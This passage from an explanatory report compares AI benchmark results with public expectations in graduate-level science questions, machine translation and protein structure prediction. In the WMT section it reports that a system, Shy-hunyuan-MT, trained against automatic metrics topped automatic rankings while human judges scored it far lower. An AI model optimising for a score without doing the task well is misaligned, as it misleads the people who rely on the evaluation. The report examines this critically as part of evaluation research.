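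The organisers first gave each proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, which specialists with graduate degrees then reviewed in two rounds. The organisers also kept a set of questions private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished version of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025. In August 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, achieved by Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. That score covers only the 2,158 questions that don't need an image. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The rise looks steeper than it should because the organisers removed the questions that earlier models could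 answer, which pushed the first scores close to zero.

When the organisers asked for a confidence level with each answer, most models also gave wrong answers with high confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 points, while GPT-5's was 50. A lay person who can't judge the chemistry therefore can't rely on how sure the model sounds, at least with models of that period.

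### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Errors in the exam account for some of the remaining gap between these scores and 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine those 98 questions. The physicists attributed 86 of the failures to a defective question or official answer, 4 to the marking and 8 to the model.

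Marking errors were more common on another physics benchmark, PHYBench. One question asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together. The model answered P / (3√6) and the official answer was √6 P / 18. The two are equal, but the marking program gave the model zero.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty HLE questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because they looked for faults only among questions the model had failed, and removing any of those raises its score. Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids, are more convincing because physicists checked every question. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

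HLE's organisers filtered out questions that models answered correctly, which probably raised the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong official answer, and that models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to find the remaining faulty questions.

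HLE has faults outside physics too. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*, and models score substantially higher on the corrected version. The raw score of 55.5% therefore understates what the models can do.

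GPQA has fewer known faults. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged 6 of 165 questions (3.6%) on which models tended to choose an answer other than the official one. A model that scores 96.4% gets about seven of Diamond's 198 questions wrong, so faulty questions could account for most of its errors.

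### Memorised answers and multiple choice

If 8% of Diamond's questions are invalid, a score of 96% is suspiciously high. The official answers to some of the invalid questions may still be the best of the four options, or models may have memorised them, which is a reasonable worry because the questions have been available for three years.

When Anthropic tested models on HLE with web search, it blocked pages known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model seemed to have looked it up. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with search and other tools and 56.8% without them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of those tests. Blocking pages doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

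CritPt is better evidence because the official solutions to its research-level physics problems are not public. Ansari and colleagues therefore had physicists work out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept, although Artificial Analysis had measured 32.3% on the full set of 70. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the physicists examined even before they repaired any questions, which suggests that most of the difference came from the marking. The 14 problems they didn't examine may be harder, but memorised answers can't easily explain such a high score.

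The multiple-choice format can't explain these results either, since CritPt and 76% of the questions on HLE require a worked-out final answer. The newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA measures how well a model retrieves information, not how well it reasons. The question about the chemists does mostly test whether one knows a phrase. But skilled people with a search engine failed at these questions, so retrieving the right information must take a good deal of understanding. For someone who needs a correct answer, the distinction also matters less than whether the model gets it right.

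### Answering questions and doing research

Whoever writes an exam question has already done much of the work of science by deciding that the question is worth asking, making it precise and establishing that it has an answer. The *Nature* paper on HLE warns that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of the kind that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. Physicists have derived new results with the help of models, but experts guided or checked the work.

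The questions that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly got wrong suggest one reason. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model used the motion of the fragments' centre of mass to calculate where they land. The principle is sound, but the fragments can land at different times, so their landing points do not describe the system at any one moment. In other cases, the model did the physics correctly but reported the wrong quantity. Such errors are easier to catch when marking a test than in research, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

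AI systems show further weaknesses on longer projects. Research & Development World describes agents that had six days and budgets of $3,000 for research. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback. Their papers received reject or strong-reject scores.

### What lay people expect

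There is little direct evidence of how well the public expects AI to answer graduate-level science questions. YouGov asked people to compare AI with college professors on thinking and with people in general on factual knowledge, whereas GPQA's baseline is specialists in their own field. A respondent could rate AI above the average person and still expect any working chemist to beat it at chemistry.

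These answers are therefore compatible with a large lag or none. To measure any lag, a pollster could describe a set of 100 graduate-level chemistry questions and ask respondents how many the best AI system would get right, and how many a chemist would.

YouGov's question about scientific research is no better a substitute. When YouGov asked it in 2025, AI had already overtaken specialists on GPQA, but later results in physics suggest that respondents who said AI was already better than professionals at research expected too much. Respondents who said AI was worse than professional scientists could have been right about research while badly underestimating how well AI answered GPQA questions.

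## Machine translation

Translation is a weaker example of an expectation lag than the other areas. In YouGov's 2023 poll, more Americans expected AI to surpass professionals at translation than at any other task, and predicting the weather came second, nine points behind. Any lag is therefore probably narrower. People may underestimate how well AI translates today, or misjudge how well it translates live speech or less common languages. Testing this requires measuring quality, which is harder in translation than in mathematics because most sentences have many good translations.

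### Counting matching words

From the early 2000s, researchers mostly scored machine translations by comparing them with a human translation of the same text, known as the reference. The best-known score is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed in *BLEU* (2002). A program counts how many of the machine's words also appear in the reference, then repeats the count for runs of two, three and four words:

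BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of pairs, and so on. B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Take the Spanish sentence "El médico canceló la cita porque estaba enfermo", with the reference "The doctor cancelled the appointment because he was ill".

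| Translation | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor called off the appointment because he was sick | 7/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 45 |
| The doctor cancelled the appointment because he was well | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |

The correct translation scores 45, and the one with a healthy doctor scores 86. Such accidents partly average out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU could rank systems fairly well when they differed widely in quality. It is much less useful when the remaining errors are single wrong words. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues note in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) that overlap scores agree less with human judgments as translations improve.

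### Learned metrics and AI judges

Newer metrics such as COMET are language models trained to predict the scores people give translations. They can treat "ill" and "sick" as equivalent, and some need no reference translation. Researchers also use a general-purpose model to evaluate a translation and list its errors.

These methods also have blind spots. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) corrupted references, for example by changing "Vicente Siso's painting" to "Pablo Picasso's painting", and scored the same translations against both versions. With the two most robust learned metrics, about a quarter of translations scored higher against the reference with the wrong name.

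Developers can also train a system to score well on a metric without translating better. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems from companies and universities on new texts. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best. Its developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal, which *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests may explain the difference. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on automatic metrics, but human judges scored it 3.2 out of 100. Systems tended to write formal Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, an error that automatic metrics would probably miss.

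Newer metrics don't always beat older ones. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics, which measured each metric's agreement with human judges on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best AI judges reached about 0.83. A simple overlap score called chrF reached 0.75, ahead of two learned metrics at 0.74 and 0.68.

### Marking errors by hand

WMT's official rankings therefore rest mainly on people. Under its usual method, a bilingual judge reads the source and the translation, marks each error as minor or major, and then gives the paragraph a score from 0 to 100. A more detailed method also records the type of each error and calculates the score from the marks. In a common version,

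penalty = 5 × major errors + minor errors

so a paragraph with one major error and three minor ones has a penalty of 8.

Human judges disagree a great deal about translation quality. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points. A difference of a few points between two systems means little unless it is based on many judgments.

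### The claim of human parity

Until 2016, Google Translate built its output largely from statistically matched short phrases. Google then replaced this method with a neural network, which processes a whole sentence and generates the translation word by word. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system made an average of 60% fewer errors than the old one in a human comparison on simple, isolated sentences.

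In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. This is a weak standard, because a test that is too noisy or too small will also fail to find a difference. Microsoft's judges also scored each sentence separately.

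Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that part of the Chinese source text was itself translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original's structure, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. The human translations were better than the machine's on text originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also distinguished the human versions from the machine's more reliably than non-experts did.

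In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. The translators preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents.

Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. Chinese writers often leave out the subject, so a translator into English may have to supply one. If an article about a businesswoman includes a sentence meaning "signed the contract on Monday", a system might write "He signed the contract on Monday". A judge would need to have read the article to know that the pronoun is a serious error. Context is also needed to notice that a system has translated a company's name in two different ways, each acceptable by itself. Judging isolated sentences hides these errors,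 which human translators rarely made.

WMT now gives whole documents to both systems and judges, and uses only texts originally written in the source language. Anyone who believed Microsoft's 2018 announcement probably expected too much of AI, at least for a few years. Kim and colleagues show that the human reference for Chinese–English ranked 12th of 16 at WMT in 2023, but that reference was a poor translation, with errors in 87% of its passages.

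### WMT results since 2024

The human reference came first in five of the six language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined for 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three for 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes that year's official ranking, which was more favorable to the human translation and placed it in the top group for 7 of 11 pairs. The two results are compatible because a top group includes every translation that is statistically tied with the leader. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, won in nine pairs.

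In 2025, human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint-best AI system in 14 of 16 pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those 15. The table gives human judges' scores for some of the pairs. Different people judged each pair, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Language pair (2025) | Human translation | Best AI system |
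|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The human translators were professionals, but nobody edited their work as thoroughly as a publisher would or as a sworn translation requires. The comparison is therefore with ordinary professional work rather than the best human translation.

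Hurried judging may also have lowered the scores of the human translations. In 2025 the judges of English–Ukrainian spent 23 seconds on a typical passage, or 0.3 seconds per source word, about the time needed to read the passage once. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-examine English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and found about seven times as many errors.

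The human translation did slightly better in some respects under this scrutiny. It tied for first place on the average of accuracy and fluency, with 83.9 points, but two AI systems beat it when the errors marked by the experts were weighted by severity and added up. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken people in accuracy while still writing less natural Russian. Russian readers could easily misjudge such translations, since they can notice awkward phrasing on their own but need the original to check accuracy.

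WMT's organisers planned to have people compare the 2026 translations side by side. The task's page, *EMNLP 2026*, also describes plans to test whether systems follow glossaries, use the right level of formality and reproduce internet slang. *Hy-MT3* reports how AI judges scored translations of the 2026 texts, which is weaker evidence than a human ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 89, and Microsoft Translator, a conventional translation service, scored 67. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two judges, got the highest score, 93. The other judge gave the leading models between 81 and 84 and Microsoft Translator 67 again, so the gap between older services and the newest models doesn't depend on a model grading itself.

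### Where translation remains weak

In 2025, the best system for translating into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored only 9.8 out of 100. Many systems instead wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. However, the human translation scored only 9.6 and the judges agreed poorly with one another, so the low scores may be partly due to the test.

Translation of less common languages has since improved quickly, at least according to AI judges. Tencent tested its models on translation between English and 64 of these languages. Its largest model averaged 93, up from 68 for the previous version, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 and Microsoft Translator 79. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain because an AI judge may miss errors in a language it handles badly, and the test sentences have been public since 2022. Someone who last tried a chatbot in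 one of these languages two years ago could easily have an outdated view.

Speech was the hardest category at WMT in 2025. The best system for Estonian scored 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. The organisers mostly blame errors in the automatic transcripts that the systems translated. The test's short video clips also don't reproduce the interruptions a live interpreter has to handle, or the need to start translating before a sentence ends.

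The high scores on fiction call for caution because the English source was a single amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty as they had the news and speech texts. Judges who look for errors may also give a flat but correct translation nearly full marks. In a separate analysis of English–Serbian translation, a researcher marked unusually natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. About 4% of the words in the human translation were in such passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A middling system called GemTrans reached nearly 6%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. One person's marks on 40 documents are limited evidence, but they suggest that style and correctness need separate scores.

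Literary translators have to decide what a phrase does in a story. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) reproduces an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" It literally means "Are you tired?", but it also shows that the person addressed is male, and in the book it is when two characters first use the informal "you" with each other. English has no direct equivalent for either. A translator might have one character start using the other's first name, which a judge comparing single sentences could mark as an addition.

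Legal translation leaves less room for invention and mistakes. WMT's organisers say they lack the means to cover it, so WMT's results provide little evidence about contracts. Omissions are especially dangerous in contracts, because a sentence can read well without the exception that decides who pays. In Tencent's sample of 5,000 real-world texts, 21% of the older model's translations left something out or added something. Tencent reports that the new model reduced that share by 74%, which would leave about 5.5%, or one text in 18. That is a poor rate for contracts that nobody checks, though it would be good for hotel reviews.

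### Translators' jobs and pay

In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. Where Google Translate use rose by one percentage point more, translators' employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that 28,000 more new translation jobs would have been created over the period without machine translation. Other differences between these places could have contributed, but the results suggest that machine translation was reducing demand for translators well before chatbots arrived.

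In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the society represents mostly literary translators, whose work is among the hardest to automate.

Median pay for interpreters and translators in the United States rose from about $57,000 in May 2023 to about $59,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech, and exclude the self-employed, who make up a large part of the profession and can lose work without being dismissed. Freelance income could therefore have fallen sharply while employees' wages remained stable.

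None of these figures measures quality. A client may switch to AI because it translates as well as a person, or because a worse translation is good enough and much cheaper. Many translators now edit machine output instead of translating from scratch, and this may produce the best results. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked human-edited machine translations highest and human translations from scratch in the middle. Its developers caution that it may simply be more lenient towards text that stays close to the source's structure.

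### Improvement that users do not see

Google Translate kept its name and stayed free when Google changed the technology behind it in 2016, so users had no new product to try and little reason to revise their opinion. Each later improvement was small, and many people opened the app only on holiday.

Occasional users also see too few errors to notice a trend. Suppose a traveller translates 50 messages a year, the app makes a serious mistake in 10% of them, and the traveller notices one mistake in five, perhaps because the reply makes no sense. The traveller then notices one mistake a year. If the developers halve the error rate, the traveller notices one every two years, which is too few to tell that the app has improved.

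Bad translations are also easier to remember than good ones. Languagehat quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a document she once received. In it, Google Translate had turned an asthma programme run by HIP, a health insurance plan, into "asthma of the hip" in Spanish. ChatGPT translated the same phrase correctly in 2025. Most people who laughed at errors like this would never have a reason to try the same text again. When a translation is good, readers may not realise that a machine produced it.

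People who translate a foreign article into their own language can tell whether the result reads well, but not whether it is accurate. If they translate their own message into a language they can't read, they can't judge either. As translations become more fluent, readers also lose clumsy wording as a sign of possible mistakes.

Many users try to check a message by translating it back, which can hide errors as well as reveal them. Zouhar and colleagues give the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of "sestra", which refers to women. Translated back into English, the word would most likely become "nurses" again, so an English speaker who can't read Czech would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

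### Evidence for a narrower lag

In August 2025, public opinion of AI's current translation quality was roughly in line with measurements. In a YouGov poll that month, 65% of Americans thought AI already translated at least as well as professionals. At WMT later that year, AI matched or beat professional translators in two-thirds of the language pairs that had a human translation. The agreement is partly luck, because the poll didn't specify languages or types of text, and professionals were still better for some languages, such as Icelandic.

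Public expectations may still have lagged on timing. AI had overtaken professional translators in several common language pairs by 2024 or 2025. Some of the 55% who in 2023 expected this within a decade may have thought it would take most of that time, but the poll recorded no dates, so their number is unknown.

Zouhar and colleagues, by contrast, write that the public still perceives machine translation as unreliable. They suggest that a single critical failure may destroy a user's trust. This is compatible with the YouGov results, since a person can believe that AI translates better than most professionals on average and still not trust it with a medical form. Their benchmark provides some support for the cautious view. It contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, each with rules that describe the mistake to look for. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but because contributors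 chose inputs that defeat leading models, it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter them.

Some buyers may rate AI translation of live speech more highly than the evidence supports. Tarre (2026), in *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans*, reports a survey of 205 people who organise multilingual meetings at large American and British companies. Two-thirds thought AI translation and captioning were better than human interpreters. The survey was published by Wordly, which sells such a service. Organisers who cannot understand the translated language also have to rely on audience complaints to learn of mistakes.

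## Protein structure prediction

Few people outside biology ever need to know the shape of a protein, so most have no reason to try this kind of AI as they might a translation app. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The test was unusually hard to cheat on, so the system's accuracy is well established, but there is hardly any evidence of what the public expected.

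### Why shape matters and why it is hard to measure

Proteins carry out many of the tasks that keep living things alive, such as digesting food, carrying oxygen and fighting infections. A cell builds each protein as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and blocking it, so chemists designing such a drug need to know the pocket's shape.

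Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but measuring its shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, a common method, researchers must produce and purify the protein, crystallize it, and work out its structure from the pattern X-rays make when they hit a crystal. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that the work can fail at any stage. In 2021, when the paper appeared, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

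Determining a single protein's structure in the laboratory takes months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, but they knew the sequences of billions.

An experiment in 1961 showed that a protein's sequence determines its folded shape, with some exceptions, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Simulating the physics is too slow for most proteins. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) put the limit at about 80 amino acids, and many proteins have several hundred.

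### A blind contest

Several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in the early 1990s, but some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994, scientists led by John Moult therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction.

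This design prevents systems from training on the answers, which are not public when the teams make their predictions. A system may still have learned from the structures of related proteins, so CASP treats proteins without known relatives as a harder category.

The main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its measured position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of four percentages:

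GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a prediction places 120 of them within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, and the score is their average, 81.25.

An average error would be a worse measure because one loose end can ruin it. If 90 of 100 amino acids are off by 0.5 Å and the other 10 by 20 Å, the root-mean-square error is

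√((90 × 0.5² + 10 × 20²) / 100) ≈ 6.3 Å

which suggests a poor prediction, although nine-tenths of the structure is nearly perfect. Its GDT_TS is 90.

Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A prediction that scores around 20 is largely random. At around 50, the chain follows the right overall course, and above 80 more and more of the details are correct. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from laboratory data. Measured structures are themselves slightly uncertain because proteins move. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) puts the resulting uncertainty in the score at no more than 0.3 points for structures measured with X-rays and 1.23 points for those measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution.

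### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species, which contain clues about the protein's shape. If the 87th amino acid is usually small in species where the 12th is bulky, and vice versa, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. Earlier programs reduced such patterns to summary statistics, while AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences directly.

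AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which represents how the two are related in space. It refines the table with attention, a technique from machine translation in which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others. The entries have to be consistent with one another. If amino acids A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair's entry using the triangles the pair forms with other amino acids.

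A second part of the network turns the table into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all of them in the same position, and moves and rotates them step by step. The system then feeds the result back through the whole network several times.

AlphaFold 2 estimates how accurate its prediction is for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between these estimates and the predictions' true accuracy. On their fitted line, an estimate of 90 corresponds to a true accuracy of about 88.6. This lets a biologist tell which parts of a prediction to trust, whereas the chatbots that took Humanity's Last Exam were often confident and wrong. General-purpose coding agents have a similar weakness with proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that they predicted structures reasonably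 well when they could search databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

Structure prediction suits AI for some of the same reasons as the board game Go, which DeepMind had worked on earlier. Bouatta and colleagues point to the huge number of possibilities, the clear score and the large amount of data. DeepMind's Go programs learned by trial and error, but AlphaFold 2 learned from the structures that laboratories had deposited over decades. It also learned from about 350,000 sequences whose structures an earlier copy of the network had predicted, after DeepMind removed the less confident predictions.

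### The result in 2020

CASP scores improved little between 2002 and 2016. Bouatta and colleagues give the median scores of the best system in the next three contests:

| Contest | Best system | All proteins | Proteins without known relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Various | – | About 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

Each contest uses new proteins, so small differences between years mean little, but a 28-point rise in two years is far too large to be due to easier proteins. The other teams in 2020 faced the same proteins and did much worse. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the best rival predictions scored below 60.

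The contest also ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations above the average their predictions are for each protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives totals of 244 for AlphaFold 2 and 92 for the runner-up.

The figure of 0.96 Å somewhat understates the error, because it leaves out the worst-placed 5% of each structure. Bouatta and colleagues give a median of about 1.6 Å, probably because they count every amino acid. AlphaFold 2 also scored below 70 on five of roughly 100 proteins. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, which it had not been trained to predict, and two had been measured by NMR, so measurement error may partly explain their low scores.

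The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unknown team was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues tested this with a microbial protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked it. They had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to do this, but a sufficiently accurate prediction of the structure can supply it. AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80, was accurate enough for them to solve the structure. The next-best predictions scored about 55 and were poor starting points.

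Specialists had expected much less. After years of slow progress, some had wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem, and Lupas and colleagues write that nobody was prepared for the 2020 result. This suggests that expectations lagged progress within the field, but measuring the lag in years would require dated forecasts.

### The database, AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) put AlphaFold 2's predictions in a free public database, which grew to more than 200 million structures in 2022. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, cites a study of how much the predictions added to the known structure of human proteins. Combined coverage from laboratory structures and computer models rose from 48% to 76% of all amino acids in these proteins, and the number of proteins with no structural information fell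 from 5,027 to 29.

*The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's 20,504 full-length human structures with an up-to-date list of protein sequences. It found that 631 structures, or about 3%, conflicted with the current sequences because biologists had corrected their records since 2021. The database has since expanded to include complexes of several proteins, and other groups have built larger collections. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas made with a system called ESMFold2.

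In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. That October, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to the biochemist David Baker for designing new proteins. The prize came unusually quickly, less than four years after AlphaFold 2's success at CASP.

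### CASP since AlphaFold 2

The contest for single proteins is close to saturation. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the best scores barely changed between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as the uncertainty of the measurements allows. Some predictions were good enough to help experimenters correct minor errors. At least one team predicted the overall fold correctly for every single-protein target, although individual teams still made some poor predictions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting the fold of a single compact unit "nearly solved".

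Large proteins remain harder to predict. Of the 21 targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three had fewer than 500 amino acids. AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall, and a few teams beat both, mostly by giving the AlphaFold systems better inputs or by generating many more candidate structures. The best single-protein results came from an automatic server, although for much of CASP's history servers had done worse than teams in which people adjusted the predictions.

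Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly in 2022 and slightly further in 2024, but were still less accurate than laboratory results. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially difficult to predict, and even the best scores were poor for three of the eight examples. This is probably because AlphaFold depends on matching changes in the sequences of proteins that have evolved together. The body makes new antibodies in response to an infection, so an antibody and its target have not had time to develop these changes.

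For the 2026 contest, CASP concentrated on antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and other areas where AI had done badly. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. The team's own supercomputer centre announced the rankings, and a first place doesn't show how close the predictions came to the measured structures, so the rankings are weak evidence on whether AI has overcome its difficulties with antibodies.

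### Moving proteins, mutations and drugs

Each protein structure in the database shows one shape, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one shape. Assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. Other proteins, or long stretches of them, are disordered, which means they have no stable shape. Any single structure is misleading for these, although AlphaFold 2's low confidence scores often indicate this problem.

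AlphaFold 2 also predicts the effects of mutations poorly. A mutation that changes one amino acid can make a protein unstable and cause disease, but it hardly changes the set of related sequences that AlphaFold 2 relies on, so the predicted shape often stays almost the same. Researchers instead run structures from the database through other programs built to estimate the damage. There are exceptions, such as in 2022, when several CASP teams correctly predicted an unusual rearrangement caused by a single mutation.

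Designing a drug requires knowing where a molecule binds to a protein and how tightly. In 2024 CASP tested predictions of both with data from pharmaceutical companies. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, placed the molecules more accurately than any of the competing teams. Its median error was just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that chemists choosing their next compound would accept errors up to about that size, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already contained similar molecules bound to them. Accuracy falls dramatically for unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

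Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. CASP scored them with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of molecules:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The best result was 0.42. If there are no ties, that means ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not help, so predicting the shape was not the only difficulty.

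### Does a prediction explain folding?

At the end of the 2020 contest, Moult announced that the structure prediction problem was solved for single proteins. Many reports shortened this to "AI has solved protein folding", which is a larger claim. Folding is the physical process by which a chain of amino acids reaches its final shape. A chain of 100 amino acids that sampled shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one, yet most small proteins fold in seconds or less. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape but does not simulate how the chain reaches it.

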